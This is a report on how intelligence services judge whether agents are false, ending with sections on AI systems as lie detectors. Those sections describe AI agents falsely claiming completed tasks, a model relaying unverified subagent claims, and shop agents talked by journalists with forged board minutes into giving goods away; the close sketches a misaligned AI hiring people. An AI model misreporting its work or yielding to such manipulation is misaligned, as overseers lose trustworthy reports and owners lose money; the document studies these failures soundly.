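The CIA's reaction against Angleton's suspicion of Soviet volunteers weakened its counterintelligence for years after he left in 1974. The Washington Free Beacon reports that many in the agency dismissed such work as "sickthink". In the 1980s, an officer who raised doubts about a source therefore risked sounding like Angleton.

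### The opponent's part

A skilful opponent produces fewer warnings, especially if he has inside knowledge, as MI5 had from decrypts and the KGB had from Ames.

The enemy's skill at deception explains why some agents passed their tests better than it explains why organisations ignored the tests that agents failed. London didn't need a brilliant enemy to make it disregard a security check that was plainly missing. Curveball had no intelligence service behind him, yet his defenders made many of the same excuses for him that handlers made for double agents.

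### Which causes recur

The most widespread cause is that the people who ran or relied on an agent also decided what a warning about him meant. This happened in British, German and American services, in war and peace, and with both double agents and fabricators. The desire for what the agent seemed to offer was almost as widespread, whether that was a secret army, a rescued regiment or a route to Zawahiri.

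Other causes were limited to particular cases or services. Only the Scherhorn case involved the fear of abandoning one's own soldiers. The reaction against Angleton was specific to the CIA. Among these cases, only the Soviet ones of the 1980s involved a spy on the handler's own staff who could explain how the service judged its agents.

MI6's experience in the Netherlands is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because it faced the same German opponents as SOE and used the same cipher system. MI6 broke off contact with van der Reyden when his security check was missing. Only weeks later, SOE carried on with Lauwers even though his was missing too. MI6 officers presumably also wanted successful agents, so ambition alone can't explain the difference. MI6 had already lost one operator to the Germans the previous summer, which may have made another capture easier to believe. SOE probably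 had no other working radio link with the Netherlands, so it had more to lose by accepting the warning. Two cases aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### What hindsight adds

All of the warnings in the table turned out to be right or at least well founded, which makes the people who overruled them look worse than they may have been. In his chapter on hindsight, Heuer described an experiment in which people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow. They later tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to the events that happened.

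Some warnings are wrong, and services are right to overrule them. The CIA was right to accept Aspillaga despite a former official's doubts, and Gerber's study suggested that most of Angleton's verdicts against volunteers were wrong. Such cases seldom become famous, so a list of disasters can't show how often a warning of a given kind is correct.

It is fairer to judge an organisation by whether it tested the warning than by whether it guessed correctly. By that standard the Dutch section, the head of Cuban operations and the officer in Amman still did badly. They didn't use checks that took little effort, such as comparing an operator's messages before and after the suspected arrest. The Soviet division did better, though it took three years to test Zhomov decisively.

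### Reports from sources the CIA already doubted

A service can also recognise that an agent is bad and still let him mislead others. Between 1986 and 1994, the CIA sent American officials reports from Soviet and Russian agents without disclosing that it knew or suspected Moscow controlled those agents.

Once Ames had betrayed the CIA's real agents, the KGB could pass chosen material through agents it had caught or supplied. According to Risen, in *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, the CIA's rules allowed the clandestine service to circulate this material as long as each report made clear that it came from a double agent or a questionable source. The rule was sensible, but readers relied on the clandestine service to give that warning.

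An independent team of analysts and operations officers spent about eighteen months assessing the damage from Ames's spying. It reviewed some 900 reports issued from 1985 onwards and found that many came from controlled agents. Some had the required warning, but 95 did not:

- 35 came from agents whom the CIA believed Moscow controlled.
- 60 came from agents whom it had reason to suspect.

Deutch said in December 1995 that three of the 95 had gone to the president. A month earlier Senator Arlen Specter, chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, had said that 11 reached presidents. Cornwell (1995) wrote in *Bogus reports to White House heap new shame on CIA* that the agency had known "almost certainly" that Moscow controlled the agents. That claim is fair for the 35 but too strong for the 60.

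Time's *The CIA* describes one officer who sent senior officials 16 reports without mentioning that they came from doubles. He argued that the material was still accurate and valuable. This is one of the two reactions Heuer had predicted, and the officer may have been right about much of the material, since feed material is mostly true. But he couldn't be sure he had separated the true parts from the false ones, and he kept readers from judging for themselves.

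Officials outside the CIA could also remove a warning label. According to Time, Air Force officials cut one from a summary they sent to Deutch, then in charge of the Pentagon's weapons purchases. They valued the report because it strengthened the case for their $73 billion F-22 fighter programme.

Powers suggests in *The CIA* that the agency had a worse motive for its silence. If secret reports from Moscow had stopped, the president would have asked why, and the CIA would have had to admit that it had lost its best sources and didn't know how. Fischer also accuses the agency of letting the Soviet division cover up its losses. Powers concedes that the investigators had no proof that would stand up in court. Some of the reports did carry warnings, which is evidence against a general policy of concealment, though some officers may still have been glad to keep the reports coming.

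The CIA's inspector general, Frederick Hitz, held 12 people responsible. All but one had retired by the time Deutch announced the results on 31 October 1995. Deutch reprimanded the one who remained, reprimanded or warned four others, and barred two more from future employment, saying he would have dismissed them had they not retired. He took no action against the other five.

Hitz also wanted three former directors, William Webster, Robert Gates and James Woolsey, to take responsibility. They protested that they could not have known the agents were under Soviet control. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Activities* (1997) notes that the CIA had suspicions as early as 1986, when the Soviets were arresting and executing the agents Ames had named. In March 1991 the inspector general also criticised the Soviet division's counterintelligence work. These facts show that the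 agency had enough information to warn its readers, but not that the directors had read the particular reports or knew the warnings were missing.

The effect on policy is disputed. Specter said that the reports had inflated American estimates of Soviet strength and might have led the United States to spend billions of dollars on unnecessary weapons. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the State and Defense Departments concluded in preliminary studies that the reports had played no significant role in any policy, doctrinal or budgetary decision. Deutch judged that the effect on weapons programmes ranged from negligible to measurable "only on the margin", and that the Soviets had not tricked American negotiators into any major arms-control concession.

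The claim about billions looks exaggerated, because the Pentagon had many other reasons to buy weapons. But the two departments were judging their own decisions, and a report can influence a decision without determining it. Deutch acknowledged that the controlled reports had helped shape the debate. He also said Ames's betrayals had made it harder for the United States to see how far Russian military technology had declined.

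## Independent review, and the cost of too much suspicion

Many of the officers who overruled warnings had recruited the agent themselves or depended on his reports. The obvious remedy is to have someone else judge the agent. That person has to see the whole file and review it repeatedly, because an agent may be captured after an earlier review. The reviewer also needs the power to stop the case, which SOE's signals staff and the examiners of the CIA's Cuban agents lacked. In Korea, by contrast, Sullivan says the polygraph examiners both uncovered and neutralised the double-agent operation.

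### The CIA's Agent Validation System

The CIA began developing a formal review process in 1987, the year Aspillaga exposed its Cuban agents, and introduced it to the clandestine service in 1991. Orleans's article in the CIA's journal describes this Agent Validation System as a counterintelligence review meant to ensure that officers thoroughly tested every source for hostile control. It was supposed to combine a standard programme of evaluation with the instincts of experienced officers. The CIA has said little in public about who does the reviewing, how often they review a case, or what finding would end the case.

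The agency's later record is mixed. It was still circulating unlabelled reports from suspect Russian agents in 1994, three years after the system began. It also never formally vetted al-Balawi before Khost, so a review had no chance to catch him.

In October 2021 the New York Times reported on a top secret cable that the CIA's counterintelligence officials had sent to every station and base. The cable said that rival services had killed, captured or probably compromised dozens of the agency's informants in recent years. It blamed poor tradecraft, too much trust in sources, haste in recruiting them and a habit of underestimating the opposition. Only some of this was a failure of validation. Testing a loyal agent's loyalty would not have saved him if a hostile service caught him by breaking into the CIA's communications. But trusting sources too much is a validation problem, and the CIA had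 introduced a system to prevent it thirty years earlier.

Ehrman wrote in 2024 that the CIA's director and its head of operations had acknowledged the losses of the past decade. He thinks experienced counterintelligence officers could have prevented or reduced the damage if they had helped manage the cases. The agency often fills counterintelligence posts with people on short assignments, although the work takes one to five years to learn. His model is Ghost Stories, the long American operation against Russian spies living in the United States under false identities, which ended with their arrest in 2010. From the start, analysts with years or decades of experience of Russia attended the planning meetings and drafted follow-up questions.

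Ehrman spent years in counterintelligence, so he is arguing for his own trade, but he is probably right about expertise. His remedy makes it harder to keep reviewers independent, though, because an analyst who has helped plan a case for ten years is almost as invested in it as the handler. A service may need one specialist who works on the case and knows it well, and another outside it who decides whether it continues.

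### What auditors found at the FBI

Much more is public about the FBI's system. The FBI calls its officers agents, but this report calls them handlers and their informants agents. Some of the FBI's rules grew out of the case of James "Whitey" Bulger, a gangster and long-term informant whose handler tipped him off so that he could flee. The attorney general's guidelines require a deeper review of any informant registered for more than five years. A joint committee of the FBI and the Justice Department then decides whether to keep using the informant, but national security informants are exempt from the committee's review.

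The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management* (2019) found that the FBI wasn't following these rules. By the FBI's count, nearly half of its long-term informants were waiting for a review in May 2019. The auditors couldn't verify the figure because the database didn't reliably show who had passed the five-year mark. Headquarters had 213 people working on validation in 2010 and 29 in 2019. The FBI had cut posts because it expected a tighter budget, and when the budget turned out less tight than expected, it gave the posts to its field offices. From July 2017 to August 2018, one supervisor, who said she hadn't been adequately trained, handled all the long-term reviews.

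The reviews had also become weaker. Reviewers looked closely at only one year of an informant's file. They listed what he had reported but did not corroborate it, and their instructions discouraged them from drawing conclusions. One committee member told the auditors that this left the people who had to decide in a "terrible decision-making position".

An FBI handler needed special approval to keep the same informant for more than five years. The auditors looked at 37 pairs who had been together that long and found that eight files gave no reason for keeping them together. The rest generally cited trust, rapport and productivity, but a handler who had grown too close to his informant would give the same reasons. The FBI produced no example of approval being refused.

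In 2018 the FBI adopted a new process in which field offices chose which informants headquarters should examine. Headquarters wrote a report for a panel in the same field office to consider, and the two discussed any disagreement. The Federalist (2019), a magazine hostile to the FBI, quotes the audit's concern that field offices might leave out their riskiest informants so they could keep using them.

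FBI officials replied that length of service was a poor guide to risk and that scarce reviewers should concentrate on the most dangerous cases. This is partly right, since most long-serving informants are presumably honest. But a patient enemy also builds a long record, and handlers become attached to their informants over time. The FBI had also dropped the requirement on its own instead of asking the Justice Department to change it.

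The best evidence for independent review comes from the joint committee, which did have the power to close a case. Between February 2016 and November 2018 it made 414 decisions, and in 33% of them it closed the informant's file or attached a condition, question or recommendation. Some of these interventions were minor, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of the informants were bad. But the committee intervened this often even though it was short of members and two officials made most of its decisions.

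### Alexander Smirnov

Alexander Smirnov, an Israeli American businessman who grew up in Ukraine, had been an FBI informant for more than a decade when he made a false report in 2020, according to Fortune (2024). He told his handler that the head of Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company, had spoken of paying Joe Biden and his son Hunter $5 million each in bribes.

*Trump's DOJ Is Helping a Convicted FBI Informant Tied to Russian Intelligence* (Corn, 2026) recounts how the FBI handled Smirnov's story. It clashed with what he had previously said about Burisma, and after a review the FBI took it no further. But in 2023 somebody passed the handler's record of the story to Republicans in Congress, who made it their main evidence for impeaching President Biden. When the FBI questioned Smirnov again, he stuck to his story and added new claims, which he said came from Russian officials. Investigators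 then checked his travel records and other evidence and concluded that the conversations with Burisma's head had never taken place.

The FBI was right to shelve the report in 2020, but it still didn't know whether it could trust the man who made it. Records of any trips he took in 2015 and 2016 already existed, and checking them in 2020 might have exposed him three years earlier.

The FBI arrested Smirnov in February 2024, and he pleaded guilty to lying and to tax evasion. Richer (2025), in *Ex-FBI informant who made up Ukraine bribery story about Biden*, reported that he was sentenced to six years. Prosecutors said he had extensive contacts with people tied to Russian intelligence. Corn suspects a Russian operation, but nobody has proved that an intelligence service directed Smirnov's lies. If none did, he was a fabricator.

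In March 2026 the Justice Department, now under President Trump, backed Smirnov's attempt to withdraw his guilty plea. The appeal concerns how the judge dealt with credit for time already spent in custody, not whether the Burisma story was true. Corn (2026) writes in *Why Is Trump's DOJ Still Helping the Russian-Linked Liar Who Smeared Biden?* that a hearing was set for 17 September, and that neither Congress nor an inspector general has reported on how the FBI handled Smirnov. It therefore remains unclear whether he ever had the five-yearly reviews that the guidelines required.

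### Angleton and the presumption of guilt

A reviewer who can stop cases can also stop good ones. James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff for twenty years, until 1974. From the early 1960s he acted on the theory that the KGB was almost all-powerful, that Soviet volunteers and defectors were probably provocations, and that a Soviet spy held a high post in the CIA.

Much of this came from Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961. According to an internal CIA history, posted online by The Black Vault, Golitsyn brought several dozen leads to American citizens, including some who supposedly worked for the agency. Angleton gave the leads to a Special Investigations Group, whose hunt for Soviet spies among CIA staff peaked in 1964 and 1965. It found none, but it damaged the careers of loyal officers, and in 1980 Congress passed a law allowing the agency to compensate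 them.

Golitsyn also predicted that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. Anyone who accepted this could treat a later defector who contradicted Golitsyn as proof that Golitsyn was right. Curveball's defenders reasoned the same way about the missing germ trucks.

Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who first met the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected in February 1964, suffered most from the theory. He said he had seen the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. This claim was suspiciously convenient, coming ten weeks after President Kennedy's murder. Nosenko had also lied about his rank and about a telegram recalling him to Moscow.

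The CIA's Soviet division, which shared Angleton's suspicions, locked Nosenko up in April 1964. It held him without trial for more than three years, first in an attic and later in a concrete cell built for him. Before his first polygraph test, officers decided to tell him he had failed, whatever the result. He never confessed to being a plant. The confinement could hardly have settled whether he was one, since a genuine defector might confess to end it and a disciplined plant might hold out.

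The CIA's Office of Security, which had not run the interrogation, re-examined the case and cleared Nosenko in 1968. The agency then paid him and employed him as a consultant. Tennent Bagley, his first case officer, still argued in *Spy Wars* (2007) that he was a false defector. Bagley pointed to real contradictions in Nosenko's story, but defectors have many reasons to inflate their importance, and the agency has stood by its decision to clear him.

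Orleans quotes Redmond as saying that Angleton's staff also paralysed work against the Soviet bloc by assuming that the KGB knew of and controlled every case. In 1971 Gerber found that most of the condemned volunteers were probably genuine, though he was judging old cases and could not be certain. His study was one contribution to a fierce argument inside the agency. After Angleton left, the study helped to make the Soviet division willing to take on volunteers again.

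### Moscow's doubts about its Cambridge spies

The Soviets made the same mistake about some of the best agents they ever had. Kim Philby in MI6, Anthony Blunt in MI5 and three other Cambridge graduates gave Moscow large numbers of secret British documents during the war. In October 1943 Moscow told its London officers that the five were double agents working for the British. Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin tell the story in *The Sword and the Shield* (1999), which is based on Mitrokhin's notes from KGB files.

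Moscow's evidence consisted mostly of things it thought could not be true. Several of the five had been known communists at Cambridge, and Moscow found it incredible that British intelligence would hire such men. It also disbelieved Philby's report that MI6 was doing no active work against the Soviet Union, because it wrongly assumed that the British were as interested in the Soviet Union as it was in Britain. Neither Philby nor Blunt had exposed a single valuable British agent in the Soviet Union or in its London embassy. The simpler explanation was that British vetting was poor and that there were no such agents to expose.

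Moscow sent eight men to London to follow the five suspects, though none of the eight spoke English. But it stayed in contact with the five because it still wanted their information about Germany, so it could keep checking their reports against other sources. By the summer of 1944 other sources had confirmed important documents from Philby, and Moscow began to trust the group again.

### Why the second error stays hidden

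Trusting a false agent can get people killed, as it did in the Netherlands and at Khost. When a service rejects a genuine agent, it loses the intelligence he would have supplied and sometimes puts him in danger. Neither error is always worse, but a service finds out about them in different ways.

A service often learns that an agent was false, though this can take decades. Colleagues may die, the agent may confess, or the government that ran him may reveal him on television, as Castro's did. A genuine volunteer whom the service turns away usually goes home and says nothing, so the service learns of its mistake only if he persists, goes elsewhere, or turns up in an archive. The CIA turned Tolkachev away several times in 1977 before it accepted him. Had he given up, the refusals would have looked prudent. Mitrokhin offered his notes to the Americans in 1992, but they did not take him seriously,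 so he went to the British, who had earlier made the same mistake with Garbo.

An invented example shows how this distorts what a reviewer learns. Suppose he assesses 100 volunteers, 70 genuine and 30 false. He accepts 50, including 10 of the false ones, and rejects 50, including 30 of the genuine ones. His service eventually discovers eight of the 10 false agents but hears about only two of the 30 genuine volunteers he rejected. Its files then show four times as many wrong acceptances as wrong rejections, when he actually made three times as many wrong rejections. If he learns from the files, he will become even stricter.

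A service can correct for this by having someone re-examine a sample of its refusals, as Gerber did. It should also watch for bad sources discrediting good ones. Ames was one of the few CIA officers who objected when GTPROLOGUE's reports discredited Fedorenko.

### What a reviewer can decide

The reviewer has more options than trusting or refusing a volunteer. Outright rejection makes sense when he has firm evidence of fabrication, or when contact would endanger people despite any precautions. Rejection is the hardest decision to reverse, so he should record his reasons and, if possible, leave the volunteer a way to come back with something better.

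Restricting a case means still taking the agent's reports, but sending him no people and little money, and telling every reader about the doubts. Moscow did much of this with Philby. Restriction suits an agent who is dangerous mainly because of what the service gives him. It offers less protection against a single important lie, because a reader who wants to believe a report may ignore the warning on it.

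Testing is better still if a test would separate a genuine agent from a false one, but the reviewer should set a date for it. The CIA took three years to offer GTPROLOGUE a way out of the Soviet Union. The restrictions should stay until the result is in.

A service that is confident an opponent controls its agent can keep running the case to learn what the opponent wants it to believe. A former CIA officer told Orleans that even the money paid to the agent isn't wasted, because KGB officers who know about the case can see that the agency pays and keeps its promises, and one of them may volunteer.

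These cases still take up officers' time, and the Moscow station kept running even the two false volunteers whom the KGB had clumsily exposed. They also depend on the opponent not finding out what the service knows. Ames ended that secrecy when he told the KGB which of its dangles the CIA had recognised. He persuaded himself that this did no harm because the KGB would not punish agents it controlled.

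## How well AI systems detect false reports from people

A service could also ask an AI system to review its agents. Unlike a handler, the system would not have recruited the agents or depend on them for promotion. It could also read an informant's whole file, whereas the FBI's reviewers looked closely at one year. But it would still have to recognise a false report. Researchers have tested this ability mainly in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Two companies have also let such models run small shops, where staff and customers could lie to them.

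### Laboratory tests

In a typical test, a model reads short statements, half of them true, and labels each one truthful or deceptive. Accuracy is the share of labels that are right, and guessing would score 50%. These studies measure truth bias as the share of all statements the model labels truthful, whether or not they are. When half the statements are true, a share above 50% means the model leans towards belief.

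Early models were more likely than people to accept statements as true. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) compared people with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, all from 2022 and 2023. People judged 59% to 64% of the statements truthful, depending on how the researchers worded the question, while the models classified 67% to 99% as truthful. GPT-3.5 identified about 1% of the lies when the question was neutral. When the researchers didn't ask GPT-4 about deception, it didn't mention the possibility, which is similar to how people behave according to truth-default theory.

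By June 2025 some models were much better. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, using three wordings of the question. In the main comparison, models that reason step by step before answering called 59% of the reviews truthful on average, against 71% for the other models. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 called 79% truthful and its ordinary model V3 only 55%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 called 91% truthful.

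OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best. With a warning in the question that a review might be deceptive, it was right 74.5% of the time, well above what people usually manage, and it did about equally well on lies and truths. However, the reviews had been public since 2011, so the models may have been trained on them, and fake hotel reviews are a narrow kind of lie.

A broader test in August 2026 was less encouraging. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested four models on 700 statements, including hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. GPT-4o and Llama 3 were from 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were newer. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, almost exactly the human average, and the models called 58.3% of the statements truthful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four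 and the most likely to judge a statement truthful.

The best models available at the end of 2026 are stronger than all of these and may do better. Their accuracy may still be limited, because a written statement may contain little evidence of whether its author is lying. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 3,653 programs that researchers had built to separate lies from truths in text. The programs' average accuracy was 74.4%, not far above the roughly 70% that people reach with structured checklists. Large language models did no better than simple statistical methods.

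Even 74% is probably too optimistic for a handler. Researchers trained most of these programs on labelled lies and tested them on more lies of the same kind, and accuracy dropped when they used a different collection. A handler has no labelled collection of his opponent's lies. The research is also weak because only about 12% of the research reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

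### Why a more suspicious judge is no better

Making models more suspicious could stop them believing too much, but it could also lead them to mistake truths for lies. An earlier set of twelve experiments by Markowitz and Levine illustrates this risk. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an article from Markowitz's university, describes how the AI judges assessed recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google released in 2024, caught 85.8% of the lies but recognised only 19.5% of the truths.

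The model judged nearly everyone to be lying, but it tended to classify what people said about their friends as true. Giving it different personas, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, made no meaningful difference.

Its accusations were only weak evidence that a statement was false. The table starts with a 20% probability that a statement is false and uses Bayes' rule to give the updated probability after each verdict.

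| Model and test | Lies caught | Truths recognised | Suspicion after "deceptive" | Suspicion after "truthful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one experiment (2025) | 86% | 20% | 21% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, neutral question (2025) | 33% | 92% | 51% | 15% |
| o3, warned of possible deception (2025) | 75% | 74% | 42% | 8% |

Gemini flagged honest people as liars almost as often as it flagged actual liars, so a flag raised suspicion by only one percentage point. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model in the hotel review study, missed two-thirds of the lies. But it seldom flagged an honest reviewer, so its flags should have more than doubled a reader's suspicion.

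Disbelief does more harm when most reports are honest. If 50 of 1,000 reports were false, a judge with Gemini's rates would catch 43 of them but also reject 765 of the 950 true ones. A handler who followed those judgments would lose most of his good intelligence, as the CIA did when Angleton's staff presumed that Soviet volunteers were provocations.

The 2026 study showed more directly that a model's level of suspicion is separate from its skill at detecting lies. Markowitz and Levine instructed the models to follow each of seven theories of deception in turn, and in half the runs also gave them passages from the research literature to consult. The models called only 32% of the statements truthful under the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details a listener could check, and 88% under truth-default theory. Accuracy stayed between 51% and 59% for all seven theories,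 and the passages didn't improve it. Markowitz and Levine concluded that a theory gave the models a rule to follow when they lacked evidence, but didn't give them any more evidence.

Levine created truth-default theory, so he had an interest in the outcome, but he did not help build the theory-guided systems or calculate the results.

Markowitz and Levine note that their models also lacked the outside evidence or confessions that usually expose a lie. Under the verifiability approach, the models judged whether a detail could be checked, but they could not check it. Investigators in Baghdad exposed Curveball with a personnel file and travel records, evidence that no analysis of his statements could have provided.

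A better test would therefore measure whether an AI system checks what it is told. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) proposes such a test for AI agents that con artists try to manipulate. The test uses logs of the software tools an agent called to score how much the agent verified. It credits the agent with recognising an attack only if the agent then keeps refusing for at least two rounds of conversation. A trial with forged papers had already shown that this condition matters.

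### Project Vend and the forged board papers

In 2025 Anthropic put a version of its Claude model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. The shopkeeper, called Claudius, ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers by written message. Employees tried to trick it, and in the first phase they talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5.

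The shop now did much better with honest customers, but people could still deceive Claudius. During a vote on a name for a second AI agent, which would act as chief executive, one employee said that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. When another employee reported seeing people steal from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer without finding out whether anything was missing.

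One change that helped was Anthropic's instruction that Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Claudius's answers became more realistic, and the procedure didn't require it to judge anybody's honesty.

In November 2025, journalists at the Wall Street Journal tried the system for three weeks. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) reports that the initial version of Claudius, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at first firmly refused to buy a PlayStation 5. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. After more than 140 messages, Katherine Long persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. When Rob Barry cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, it set every price to zero. It also bought the PlayStation and gave it away.

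The next version used Sonnet 4.5 and added the AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius. Long produced a document supposedly proving that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom, and forged board minutes suspending Seymour's authority and all profit-making sales.

Claudius recognised the minutes as probably fabricated and warned Seymour of an attempted fraud. Seymour sensibly ordered Claudius to accept nothing until one of four named people confirmed that the meeting had taken place. But after the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the coup, and everything was free again.

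They therefore failed after detecting the lie. F Section also went back to trusting Noor Inayat Khan's messages after doubting them, but it had at least received new answers. The Wall Street Journal mentions no confirmation from any of the four people Seymour named. Confirmation might not have helped, because one of the four was a "Rob", presumably the Rob Barry who had made up the rule about free goods.

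Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI-run businesses, suggested that Claudius's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. As the window fills, a model can more easily lose track of its goals and instructions. If this explanation is right, the agents may have forgotten their conclusion without anyone refuting it. The published messages don't show whether this happened or whether Long persisted until they gave in.

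In either case, the software could have protected the shop by blocking any change of prices to zero until a particular person approved it through a separate channel. Like an early search of al-Balawi at Khost, this safeguard would have worked whatever those in charge believed.

The trial is weaker evidence about serious uses of AI than its comic failures suggest. The journalists were trying to break the system, the losses were small, and Anthropic said this version had fewer safeguards than the Claude it offers the public. Newer models may also resist deception better. Still, the agents gave in to documents they had called fraudulent.

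### Luna and the forgotten handbook

Andon Labs later opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, in April 2026. Its AI manager, Luna, had a budget of $100,000 and a company card. Luna chose the stock, interviewed applicants by phone and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna ran the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

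Luna also wrote an employee handbook. Under its attendance rule, reported in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna formally recorded six of these and let the other 11 pass, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a report by The Decoder. On one shift the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

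Luna gave informal warnings and arranged extra training but did not apply its own rule. Andon Labs said the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. The company eventually told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and consider whether the employee was right for the job. Luna first recommended a formal warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that a member of Andon's staff then told Luna the employee had already received warnings, and that Luna agreed to a dismissal after further prompting. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

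Nothing in these accounts suggests that the employee lied to Luna. The employee had six recorded late arrivals, and three called for a formal warning if they fell close enough together. Luna had the information it needed but did not connect it with the rule, and someone had to remind it even of its own warnings.

This failure differs from believing a false report, though the result can look the same from outside. The DIA made a comparable mistake when it failed to connect its own fabricator notice with the Iraqi major's report. Luna and the DIA both needed a record that linked each new item to what they already knew, and something to make them consult it. Being better at detecting lies would not have helped either of them.

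Luna did sometimes act on what it saw. According to Claw Times, NBC News reported that Luna tightened the rules on phone use after a camera image showed an employee on a phone during a quiet hour. That took only one image, whereas the lateness was a pattern over weeks.

The Star and TechFeed report that Luna was using Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web reports that it was using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs replayed the case with other models and said that the most advanced would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. But it is easier to agree to dismiss somebody when asked than to notice without prompting that a rule has applied for weeks.

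### What an AI system would do better than a human handler

An AI system could do much of the comparison that the human handlers neglected. It could have compared Lauwers's first message that lacked a true check with the 17 correct ones before it, and listed every question Zhomov avoided and every excuse he gave. It could compare every new report with every old one, however many there were. Luna's case shows that someone has to build this routine into the system. An ordinary program that matched arrival times against the rota would have flagged the employee within the first few weeks.

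An AI system also has no career that depends on the case and, unlike Blizard, no earlier decisions of its own to defend. But it may still be too ready to go along with an agent. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which led it to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Barkett and colleagues similarly suspect a link between truth bias and sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users.

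An AI system's most serious disadvantage is that it often has only text and pictures as evidence. The Wall Street Journal's shop was a set of cabinets and a fridge with no sensors or locks. One journalist loaded the goods and recorded the stock, so Claudius had to rely on someone in the newsroom that was trying to fool it to know what it had. A human manager could have walked over and counted the cans. Luna's cameras gave it some independent evidence, but people in a shop know where the cameras point and can act out of view.

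### Why a second copy is a weak reviewer

A second copy of a model costs little to run and could review what the first believes. Project Vend tried something close to this with Seymour, which used the same model as Claudius. After Seymour took over, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic concluded that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect of the same model.

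Suppose a reviewer misses a quarter of all lies, as o3 did at its best. If a second, independent reviewer with the same error rate also reads every report, a lie gets past both only one time in 16. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and makes exactly the same mistakes, a lie gets past both one time in four. With real copies the rate falls somewhere in between, because a model's answers vary a little from one run to the next and a different instruction can change what it looks for. Agreement between copies is still weaker confirmation than it looks, like agreement between MI5's double agents.

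Some of the best evidence on AI reviewers comes from AI agents' reports on their own work, which differ somewhat from reports by people. Agents sometimes say they have finished a task when they haven't. According to *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), research on such claims found that confident language swayed AI judges. Given one false claim and one honest one, the best setup would have picked out the false one at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

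Independent evidence seems to help more than a second opinion in catching false reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that AI agents falsely claimed success in 44% to 52% of cases in some simulated customer-service settings, but in only 3% where an independent process could verify what they had done. The settings differed in other ways too, so verification may not explain the whole gap. Still, an intelligence service would probably gain more by giving its second reviewer a different source of information, such as travel records or sensor data, than by running the same model again on the same messages.

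An opponent who can get a copy of the model, for instance because it is publicly available, can also try out a false story on it and revise the story until the model rates it as true. He can't rehearse this way on the officer who will question him. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this. A language model, Llama 3.3, reworded lies up to ten times and was given a lie detector's score after each attempt. The detector had confidently caught all of these lies in their original wording, but it missed about nine in ten after they were reworded.

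## What doubled and lying recruits would mean for an AI that directs people

Claudius needed somebody in the newsroom to fill its cabinets, and other AI systems will need people for physical work too. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might recruit or hire people for this work without meeting them. Its recruits could then deceive it, as captured operators deceived their handlers in London. How much this would protect everyone else depends on how well the AI could check its recruits and how much it would lose if some of them deceived it.

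### A marketplace where software hires people

AI systems can already hire strangers. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, was advertising more than 787,000 profiles by early December. A person or an AI agent posts a task and specifies the place and the proof required, such as a photograph or screenshot. The site holds the payment in escrow until the hirer reviews the proof and approves the work.

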